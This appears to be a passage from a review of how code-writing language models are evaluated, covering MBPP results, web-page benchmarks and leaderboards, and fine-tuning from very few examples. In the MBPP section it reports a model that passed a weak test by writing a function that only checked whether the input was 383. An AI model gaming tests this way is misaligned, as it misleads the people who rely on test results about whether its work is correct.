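Web text contains some Python, so part of the apparent benefit from English might come from stray code. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added a known quantity of Python to the pretraining text, about as much as would have explained the benefit on its own. If stray code were the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it grew 4.5 times as large. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the English. The formula is less certain. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024)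 fits a different one, with a "transfer gap" that remains however much pretraining a model receives, and acknowledges that other formulas might predict better still.

### Three examples or 374

The best stand-ins for the large GPT-3 are general models from Google with up to 137 billion parameters, which Austin, Odena and colleagues tested in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). The models' pretraining data included tutorials and question-and-answer sites but no collection of source code files, and about 0.7% of the data was pages with code.

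Austin and colleagues wrote a new test, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), with 974 tasks such as removing all the spaces from a text. Each task has a short description, usually one sentence, and three unit tests, which are included in the prompt. They used 500 of the problems for testing and took 80 samples for each. Given three worked examples in the prompt, the largest model solved 59.6% of the problems in at least one sample without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for only 100 steps on 374 other problems added about ten percentage points at most model sizes.

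They also varied the number of worked examples given to the largest model:

| Examples in the prompt | Problems solved by any of 80 samples | Share of samples that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

The first example raised the share of problems solved the most, and the share stopped rising after the second. This fits the idea that examples mainly show the model what kind of answer to give, since two or three short functions can hardly teach it Python. The comparison with no examples is a little uncertain because those prompts gave only the function's name, so they may have differed in more than the number of examples.

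The choice of examples in the prompt mattered more than their number. The model solved 60% of the problems with one set of examples but far fewer with many other sets. Its failed programs often used a data structure that was copied from an example and did not suit the problem. Combining the results from several sets raised the total to 66.4%, so no single prompt had revealed everything the model could do.

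A Google model with 8 billion parameters, smaller than the GPT that scored zero on HumanEval, solved 35% of a sample of 100 MBPP problems within 80 attempts at each. After Austin and colleagues clarified the problems' wording and corrected some of the tests, it solved 45%. Small size alone therefore does not explain GPT's score of zero. The Google models were given worked examples, attempted a different set of problems, and were pretrained on text that somewhat over-represented pages with code, and any of these could have contributed to the difference in results.

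Memorised answers do not seem to explain the results. Only 3.3% of the MBPP problems had more than half of their solution's lines anywhere in the pretraining text that Austin and colleagues checked. Weak tests inflated the scores somewhat. When the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems, about 12% of the apparent successes failed. One task was to recognise Woodall numbers, a mathematical sequence. The only positive example among its tests was 383, and the model wrote a function that checked whether the input was 383.

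In a second experiment, Austin and colleagues asked for solutions to a dataset of mathematical word problems, either in Python or in a small notation made for that dataset, in which an answer looks like `add(n1,n2) | divide(n3,#0)`. With four worked examples, the largest model solved 33.4% of the problems in Python but only 16.7% in the notation. A few examples evidently helped much more with a language the model had already been trained on than with an unfamiliar one. After fine-tuning on more than 19,000 problems, the model solved 81.2% in Python and 83.8% in the notation. It is harder to tell whether the fine-tuning taught the model to solve such problems or mostly taught it the required format, because the scores rose so much in both languages.

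The same models were poor at predicting a program's output, even though they could write programs. When asked what a correct MBPP solution would return for a given input, the largest model was right at most 29% of the time under any of the prompts tried. It did no better when the prompt included the code than when it included only a description and some sample outputs.

### Why layouts looked better than functions

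Page markup can still work with errors that would break a function. If HTML lacks a closing tag, the browser inserts one where it probably belongs and still displays the page. A missing bracket could break Shameem's JSX, but a wrong margin or a misspelt colour would only change how the page looked.

The parts of a simple page are also largely independent. Suppose a model gets each part of a task right nine times out of ten. A page with five elements will have four and a half good ones on average, which would impress most viewers, but a function with five steps will work only 59% of the time, because every step has to be right. Codex's success rate fell even faster when Chen and colleagues tested it on chains of simple operations, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

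People judging code by eye can also miss programs that run without crashing but give wrong answers. These made up over 63% of the failures of Austin and colleagues' largest model. Asked for the largest number that could be formed from a list of digits, it wrote code to find the largest digit, a much more common exercise. Hendrycks and colleagues print a GPT-2 program that sets up tables of factorials as an experienced competitor might, but passes none of its tests. To notice a function's wrong answer, somebody has to run it and know what to expect. The viewer of a web page sees the output at once, but has usually not specified it closely enough for much of it to count as wrong.

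With three examples in its prompt, Google's largest model solved 58.4% of the MBPP problems within 80 attempts, though only 16.8% of its samples were correct. A developer who kept trying and posted only the best result could therefore have shown success on most of the problems. Austin and colleagues also let people reply to the model with up to four one-sentence hints on each of 50 MBPP problems with clarified wording, and the share solved rose from 30% to over 65%.

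GPT-3 and Codex did score fairly well on short requests with matching examples, the conditions closest to Shameem's. Jain, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2021), in *Jigsaw*, typically gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 four or five pairs of English descriptions and code for Pandas, a Python library for handling tables. They then asked for code to do something similar and ran it on test cases. Across two sets of tasks, GPT-3 and Codex produced correct code about 30% to 60% of the time, with no change to their weights.

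This setup was more lenient than Shameem's because the software searched a bank of examples for those most like each request and counted a success if any of several candidates passed. The choice of examples affected the results. Asked to delete the text "Name:" from a column of a table, GPT-3 wrote a correct line when it had relevant examples. Without them, it called a function named `remove`, which sounds right but does not exist in that part of Pandas.

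## Benchmarks and user votes on web page code

A unit test can check a function because the function has a right answer. A web page seldom has one. Suppose that somebody asks for "a newsletter page with a red heading, an email box and a blue Subscribe button that thanks people when they click it", and a model returns this:

```
<h1 style="color: red">My newsletter</h1>
<input placeholder="Your email">
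<button style="background: blue; color: white">Subscribe</button>
```

The page looks right, but the button does nothing. Another model writes the same three lines and adds `onclick="this.textContent='Thank you!'"` to the button, so its label changes when a visitor clicks it. Until then, the two pages look the same. A third model also makes the button work, but puts the form beside the heading instead of below it.

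Researchers can evaluate a dead page, a working page and a rearranged page by comparing each one with a reference design, having an automated user operate it, or asking people to choose between two pages. Which page comes out best depends on the method.

### Comparing a page with a reference

In *Design2Code*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models a screenshot of a real web page and asked for code to reproduce it. They began with 127,900 pages from C4, a public collection of web text. After they removed pages that were too long or too simple, replaced pictures with placeholders and checked the rest by hand, 484 remained. They later added 80 harder pages, many of them very long or not in English.

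To score a copy, their software finds the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs the blocks with the most similar wording. It then calculates five scores. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o, the best model on the main set, when it received only the screenshot and an instruction.

| Score (out of 100) | Calculation | 484 pages | 80 hard pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-match | Area of the paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks, counting both screenshots | 93.0 | 56.6 |
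| Text | Share of characters that paired blocks have in common | 98.2 | 89.8 |
| Position | 1 minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances between paired blocks, as a fraction of the page | 85.5 | 78.6 |
| Colour | Closeness of the text colours to a human eye | 84.1 | 81.9 |
| CLIP | Similarity of the whole screenshots, with the text masked, according to an image-recognition network | 90.4 | 87.1 |

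If a designer's reference for the newsletter looks exactly like the dead page, the dead page and the working page both get full marks, because the software never clicks anything. The rearranged page scores lower than both. If its button is a quarter of the page's width from where the designer put it, the position score for that button is 75%.

A copy can also leave out an essential part and lose little of its score. Suppose the heading covers six units of area, and the email box and the button cover one unit each. If a copy leaves out the email box and nothing else moves, the paired blocks cover 14 of the 15 units in the two screenshots, so Block-match is 93%. The text, position and colour scores count only paired blocks, so they stay at 100% even though nobody can sign up for the newsletter.

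Similarity to the original is a sensible goal when a designer has already settled how the page should look, but it is a poorer measure of quality. Si and colleagues showed five annotators each of 100 original pages next to a copy by GPT-4V, an earlier model, and took the majority view. The annotators judged 49% of the copies close enough to replace the original and 64% better designed than the original.

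These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are more than two years old and the pages are static. *IWR-Bench* extends the method to interactive behaviour. In each of its 113 tasks, taken from 100 websites, the model receives a video of somebody using a site, along with the site's images and other files, and must rebuild the site so that it responds in the same way, so a page that doesn't respond to the user would fail.

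### Sending an automated user

In *WebGen-Bench*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the finished site does what the request asked, since a one-line request comes with no reference page to compare it with. They wrote 101 requests with the help of GPT-4o, which also drafted test cases. People then filtered and corrected the drafts, leaving 647 cases, or about six per site. Each case gives an action to take on the site and the expected result.

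For the newsletter page, one case might be to type an address, click Subscribe and expect a thank-you message. A web-navigation agent, which is a model that can read a page, click and type, tries this on the running site and reports yes, partial or no. *WebGrader* (2026) gives the usual scoring formula:

accuracy = (number of yes + ½ × number of partial) / 647

The working and rearranged pages pass this case, and the dead page fails it. The dead page would still earn some marks, because other cases check only what a site displays or how it looks.

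In May 2025, the best combination Lu and colleagues tested, the model DeepSeek-R1 with the site-building tool Bolt.diy, scored 27.8%. By October 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues had run seven newer models on the same 647 cases and on 844 website tasks from Cookie-Bench, where an evaluating model chooses its own actions on each site and then scores it (*WebViSE*, 2026).

| Model | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Cookie-Bench total (out of 100) |
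|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58.1% | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 94.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 91.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 53.5% | 93.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.9% | 90.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50.4% | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 46.3% | 87.1 |

The same models lose about a tenth of the marks on Cookie-Bench and more than two-fifths on the other benchmark. Part of the gap is probably due to more lenient grading on Cookie-Bench, which has no checklist, so a missing feature doesn't lower the score if the evaluator doesn't look for it.

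Errors by the automated user may explain another part of the lost marks. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed check may mean that the site lacks a feature or that the automated user could not find it. But such errors are unlikely to account for most of the marks lost on WebGen-Bench. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports 85.6% there for a system that works from a picture of the home page and tests its sites as it builds them. The system has too much help for a fair comparison with the table, but its score suggests that a good enough site can pass most of the cases.

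Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, tried to reduce the uncertainty with a technique from software testing. Their tool attaches a counter to every statement of a site's JavaScript. An agent then explores the site for up to 100 steps without knowing the marking criteria. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that has not yet run and suggests what to try. If the agent missed an "unsubscribe" function behind a small menu on a newsletter site, for example, the counters would show that the function had not run. On sites by Claude Opus 5, this guidance raised the median share of functions that the agent triggered from 91.9% to 94.3%. When the share stayed below 70%, the cause was usually a fault in the site, such as a first page that crashed.

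Their 369 requests come from real users of an internal company service. The median length is 105 characters, about the same as the newsletter request, and the researchers classed 63% of the requests as not fully specified. A model has to guess what such a request leaves out, whereas *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) lets the model ask. In that benchmark, simulated users with four personas make ambiguous or misleading requests, and the model can ask them questions, write code, check the result on screen or submit it.

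### Asking a model to judge

Test cases can reliably check whether a button responds, but they are of little use for judging whether a page looks cramped or unfinished. Many benchmarks therefore use another model to score the pages. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) has 1,825 tasks, including games, simulations and web applications. Software runs each result and takes three screenshots in sequence during an interaction. A model that accepts images then scores the screenshots against a checklist written for that task and covering ten aspects of quality.

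If the scripted interaction includes a click on Subscribe, the later screenshots will show "Thank you!" on the working page and an unchanged label on the broken one. Otherwise, the judge has the same evidence for both pages. According to *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026), recent benchmarks have turned to automated users because neither fixed rules nor model judges easily capture how a page behaves in use.

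WebCraftBench combines the two approaches. For appearance and ease of use, one model argues for the site, another lists its defects, and a judge weighs their claims against the recorded evidence. The judge does this five times, and the software drops the highest and lowest marks. An agent also checks 5,088 criteria, about 14 per request, and may count a criterion as met only if it can cite evidence from the running site, which excludes code that never ran.

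Seventeen models built all 369 sites. Each satisfied between 87% and 98% of the functional criteria, and Claude Opus 5 came first overall. GPT-5.6-Sol came second, though it was last of seven in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Its sites had the highest marks for appearance but only the sixth highest for ease of use. The two teams ran the model differently. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a very high setting for reasoning effort, while Sun and colleagues list the model as "Standard". A model's rank can therefore reflect how hard the testers tried to get good work out of it.

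### Letting users vote

LMArena, a company now called Arena, ranks models by having the public compare them. On WebDev Arena, a visitor types a request, two randomly chosen models each build a page, and the visitor picks the better of the two pages, shown side by side (Willison, *WebDev Arena*). Willison added that it was really a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, the tools the models had to use.

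Visitors choose their own tasks. According to LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, the largest categories were website design (15.3% of requests), games (12.1%) and clones of existing products (11.6%). Shameem's copy of Google's home page would count as a clone.

Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. It gives every model a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, a model with score *a* beats a model with score *b* with probability

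1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time. The scores are relative, so they don't measure how often a model's pages work, and some model would still rank first even if the buttons failed on every model's pages.

In November 2025, LMArena launched Code Arena, where models build an application in steps by creating and editing files and running the code, according to TestingCatalog's *lmarena launches code arena for full cycle ai model evaluation*. In December 2025, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) listed 66,698 votes on 31 models and a top score of 1,518. By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed 391,241 votes on 90 models, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1,654.

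The front-end ranking for 23–29 November 2026 appears in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's results:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,822 ± 15 | 2,159 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,820 ± 11 | 5,121 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,773 ± 9 | 6,973 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,769 ± 15 | 2,091 |
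| 5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,765 ± 14 | 2,308 |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,764 ± 8 | 9,541 |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1,752 ± 16 | 1,794 |

The top two are tied within the margin of error, and the order from third to ninth place is also uncertain. The lead changes quickly. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 was first with a score of 1,679, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported. By late November it was 23rd with 1,658, and the formula predicts that Claude Fable 5.2 would beat it in about 72% of votes.

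A model's skill at building web pages is also a poor measure of its general ability. When Kimi K3 led the front-end ranking, it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved nearly 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 was only eighth in Arena's general ranking that November.

A visitor's vote between the dead page and the working page depends on whether they click. A visitor who only looks has no reason to prefer either. If the dead page also has a better typeface and a pleasant background, it will probably win.

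Liu and colleagues found a similar case when they compared their automatic scores with human votes. Two models each built a Sudoku game. One looked good but crashed as soon as the player entered the game, while the other was plain but worked. The plain one got clearly higher automatic scores, but the human voted for the one that crashed. The voter may have cared more about looks or may never have started a game, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

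### How far automatic scores agree with people

Automatic scoring is much cheaper than collecting votes, so several teams have checked whether its results match the votes. Random guessing between two pages would match a human voter's choice half the time.

| Benchmark | Human judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Design2Code | Which of two copies is more like the original | 79.9% |
| WebCraftBench | Which of two sites is better, for 197 pairs | 85.3% |
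| FrontendBench | Expert checks of specific behaviours | 90.45% |
| ArtifactsBench | Expert comparisons, in a study of 280 cases | up to 90.95% |

These figures do not rank the benchmarks, because the people were answering different questions. Experts can more easily settle whether a menu opens than which of two menus is nicer. *UI-Bench* (2025), which reports the FrontendBench figure, says the figure concerns particular behaviours, not overall taste.

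The figure for Design2Code comes from a statistical model that Si and colleagues fitted to half of their human comparisons and tested on the other half. In that model, a copy whose wording was closer to the original was slightly less likely to win when other scores were equal. People evidently looked at layout and colour and paid little attention to the text. Si and colleagues concluded that human choices should not be the only standard, which seems right, since a newsletter page with the wrong email address on it is a bad copy even if nobody notices.

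Six annotators had reviewed the votes behind WebCraftBench's 85.3% agreement and corrected those they thought careless, so the votes were cleaner than ordinary ones. Agreement was 73.8% for the pairs with the most similar automatic scores and 90.9% for all the others.

The main judge in WebCraftBench was Claude Opus 4.8, which might favour a related model such as Claude Opus 5. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 5 still came first, and 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order. However, the marks changed a good deal, and the average for ease of use rose from 60.1 to 75.7. A mark of 70 from a model judge therefore means little unless it is compared with other marks from the same judge.

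Agreement is easier to reach on the ranking of models than on single pages, because errors average out over hundreds of tasks. ArtifactsBench reports 94.4% consistency with the ranking of WebDev Arena. WebCraftBench's ranking has a correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's, where 1 would mean an identical order. Liu and colleagues also found that models whose sites look good tend to make sites that are easy to use, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation among individual sites was only 0.36. A leaderboard can therefore help somebody choose a model, but they still have to test the page that the model produces.

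### Faults that a good score can hide

Suppose the working page replaced its `button` with a `div`, a plain container, styled to look the same. A screenshot would not change, and a mouse click would still bring up the thank-you message, so the page could do well under all three methods. But the Tab key skips an ordinary `div`, so a person who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse could not reach it. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes counting violations of WCAG, the standard guidelines for accessible web pages, instead of relying on visual similarity alone.

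Security faults are just as hard to see. If a site inserts whatever visitors type straight into its pages, someone can type code instead of a name, and the code will run in the browser of the next person who views the page. None of the scoring rules above specifically tests for this, and a voter who spent a minute requesting a page is unlikely to try it.

Benchmarks give unusual input a little more attention. A fixed test case that enters a sensible address won't reveal that the box also accepts "hello". Liu and colleagues instruct their exploring agent to test boundary conditions, so it may find such a fault, but it isn't guaranteed to.

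Visitors also cannot judge maintainability, or how easy the code will be to change later. ArtifactsBench does score code quality. The survey recommends measuring how often code reuses its components, and extending benchmarks beyond the visible page to databases and deployment. The newsletter button is an example of this gap, since even the working page displays a thank-you message without saving the visitor's address.

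A high score also does not show how much of the page the model had seen before. The pages in Design2Code came from the public web, where developers also collect training data. Liu and colleagues keep their requests private, which should prevent a model from memorising the test but also prevents outsiders from checking it. Private requests can still describe familiar tasks. For example, a model can build a Sudoku game for a request it has never seen because the web contains many Sudoku games.

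### Training for web pages on purpose

Researchers now openly train models to build web pages, as OpenAI did not with GPT-3, and they often use the same kinds of signal that the benchmarks measure. Lu and colleagues published 6,667 website requests for training alongside their test. They fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on examples of Bolt.diy building sites for some of these requests, and it scored 38.2% on the test. The best model they had tested without such training scored 27.8%. Another public dataset, WebCode2M, contains 2.56 million pairs of designs and code.

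*WebGen-Agent* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a model builds a site in steps and receives feedback from screenshots and from an agent that operates the site. *WebGen-R1* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to produce sites that work and look good. Both papers report the trained models' results on WebGen-Bench. If a model trained this way makes a button that responds to clicks, that is an intended result of its training.

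A high score in 2026 is therefore no evidence of an unexpected capability, though it does not prove that the ability came only from special training. *ArtifactsBench* found in 2025 that general models trained to follow instructions often did better than specialist ones, so building a good page evidently takes more than practice with code. The makers of the leading commercial models disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how much of the ability comes from special training.

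Prompting still makes a measurable difference to these heavily trained models. Sun and colleagues extracted 864 short descriptions of design techniques from existing websites and added a few relevant ones to each request. This raised Claude Opus 5's score on WebGen-Bench from 56.8% to 60.1% with no change to its weights, while randomly chosen descriptions lowered it to 50.7%. The difference between relevant and random descriptions was thus more than nine percentage points, compared with about twelve between the best and worst of the seven models.

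A fair repeat of the 2020 experiment would need a base model with no special training in web pages. Current benchmarks could supply the requests and the scoring. But almost any large collection of recent web text contains code that earlier models wrote and many examples of people asking for it, so even a new base model would have trained on more relevant examples than GPT-3 did.

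## Training experiments with very few examples

Shameem showed GPT-3 two samples without changing its weights. Since 2023, researchers have tested a similar idea by fine-tuning a model on a small number of examples and comparing it with models trained on many more. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics or general knowledge, so if they work as well as a hundred thousand, the model probably already had most of the ability.

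This inference can go wrong in two ways. First, the score may have risen only because the model now finishes its answers and formats them properly. Second, the model may have had much more help than the small number of examples suggests. Somebody may have picked the examples from a pool of millions, a stronger model may have written the solutions, or the model may have practised on a single example a million times.

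### A chat assistant from 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good responses. Of these examples, 750 came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

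Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA's answer or had no preference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In another test, training a smaller LLaMA model on up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave its answers.

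None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with more than one exchange. The model could still hold such a conversation, but in six out of ten tests it failed to follow the user's instructions within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and trained the model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small test, but such a large change from 30 dialogues is hard to explain unless the model already had most of the ability.

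The main weakness of the experiment is that it measured which answers people preferred, and people can prefer a friendly, well-organised answer even if it contains a mistake.

### Style levels off early, but accuracy keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that such preference comparisons can be misleading. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. When GPT-4o judged the two copies' answers to mathematics problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24% of the time. But the LIMA copy solved only 14.7% of the problems, while the copy trained on mathematics solved 46.5%.

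In their main experiment, they trained models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that require several facts. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a few hundred examples were clearly too few to reach the models' best results.

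Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, as expected under the hypothesis, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew. A researcher who only glanced at the answers after 100 examples might have concluded that the model had learned the task.

These results show that a small dataset is not enough for every task. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds new capabilities, since accuracy would also rise if training only made a model use its existing methods more consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations, writing that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute the dispute partly to undefined terms in the original hypothesis, and propose task complexity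 as a more exact measure.

Facts are an easier case, because pretraining cannot have taught a model about an event that happened after its pretraining data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues assembled 100 such news events and trained Llama-3 8B on them. Copies that had first learned to answer questions in several steps made better use of the new facts than copies that had not. Post-training can therefore add knowledge. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, who claimed only that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining.

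### Competition mathematics from about 1,000 solutions

In early 2025, two teams reported that fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions was enough for a model to solve mathematics problems much harder than those in GSM8K, which take a few steps of arithmetic. Both teams used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, began with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a small mathematics model could solve within a few attempts, and then those that much stronger models usually solved. They collected solutions to the remaining 817 problems from people and AI models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and chose those that explained each step and included checks of the results.

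Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

Both teams used AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems for strong high school students, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

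| Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% | Ye and colleagues |
| 817 (LIMO) | 57.1% | 94.8% | Ye and colleagues |
| 100,000 (NuminaMath) | 6.5% | 59.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | 50.2% | 80.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| 1,000 (s1) | 50.0% | 93.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
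| 59,000 (the full s1 pool) | 53.3% | 92.8% | Muennighoff and colleagues |

The two teams report different AIME scores for the same model before fine-tuning, so the gain depends partly on how one measures it. Across ten benchmarks, Ye and colleagues' model scored an average of 22.9 percentage points higher than the original model. Their headline figure of 40.5 points is its lead over the model trained on NuminaMath, which did worse after fine-tuning than before.

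NuminaMath and OpenThoughts also differ from LIMO in the quality of their solutions, so the results do not show how much the number of examples matters. The comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues is better controlled because the larger dataset contains the smaller one and the same model wrote all the solutions. But the AIME scores after training on 1,000 and 59,000 examples differ by only one problem. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small dataset to 20 points in favour of the large one. AIME has too few problems to show whether the other 58,000 examples were useless or quite valuable.

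More data does seem to help. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6% on AIME, well above both small-data models. It also mattered which examples were chosen. s1 scored only 36.7% on AIME when its 1,000 examples were drawn at random from the higher-quality part of the pool.

Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 dataset were correct, according to the model that graded them. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. The fine-tuned model still became much more accurate, so it evidently did not need a correct answer to every training problem. They then raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or by two problems, without further training. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" instead, which often led the model to check its work.

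Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was already in the model and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the conclusion that this ability is latent in the pretrained weights, but it relies on the same s1 model, so it does not count as a replication.

The main weakness of both experiments is that they started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rather than a base model. Alibaba had already trained this model to follow instructions, and it could solve about four-fifths of MATH500. The experiments show that the model needed little further training, but they don't show how much of its ability came from pretraining.

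Ye and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. This model has the same architecture and size as the newer one, but its pretraining data contained less high-quality mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, so the small dataset was not enough by itself. However, the two models' post-training also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

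### One problem and a million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training dataset to a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that Alibaba pretrained for mathematics.

One of the training problems is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, when the pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the dataset gives 12.8. The model hardly needed to learn the method, since in 128 attempts before training, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 and another 6.3% were 12.8.

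In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem without being given a worked solution, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers match, the average reward is 0.25, so training weights each correct answer by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25, before rescaling.

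Wang and colleagues put 128 copies of the problem into each training step and sampled eight answers to each copy, for 1,024 attempts per step. The run on the wind problem used only one example but a lot of training, reaching its best average score after 1,540 steps, or nearly 1.6 million attempts.

Training on the wind problem raised the model's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a geometry problem instead raised it to 73.6%, the same score as with a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Wang and colleagues had ranked the problems by first training on the whole set. Many others worked nearly as well as these two, including some with low rankings, so the two were not rare exceptions.

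They then varied the treatment to find out where the improvement came from.

| Treatment, using the wind problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| A solved example in the prompt, with no change to the weights | 59.0% |
| Training with a reward for the wrong answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Training that encourages varied output, with no reward | 63.4% |
| Training with a reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% |
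| Training with a reward for the answer 12.8 | 72.8% |

The researchers did not choose which stage of training to report in the same way for every row, so only large differences are informative. Rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong, produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained. Before training, the model often gave no final answer, and on one problem it just repeated the word "Highlight". To check whether the marking software had missed correct answers in unusual formats, the researchers used a second model that accepted any format, and the initial score was almost the same. The early training therefore seems to have made the model complete its work, not just present it differently. The remaining 7.4 points are better evidence of improved reasoning.

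Few-shot prompting achieved much of this improvement without training. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one solved example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. The choice of example mattered here too, as one of the standard examples from Qwen's evaluation software raised the score to only 54.0%.

The findings held less well on other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with one example and to 43.2% with all 1,209, so training helped little in either case. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba base model not specialised in mathematics, one example raised the score from 3.2% to 43.6%, but the full set raised it to 57.2%. One example greatly improved several Qwen models, but it did not consistently match the full set.

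### Random rewards and leaked test problems

If rewarding a wrong answer can raise a score by 21 points, the model may not be learning from the reward. Other researchers tested this by assigning rewards at random. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or became worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

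The review describes three competing explanations for why the training updates did not cancel out, even though the random rewards were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

One possible explanation is clipping, a limit in the training method that stops a single update from changing a token's probability too much. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72% but can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%. Random updates may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes solutions in the style of computer code, which often work well.

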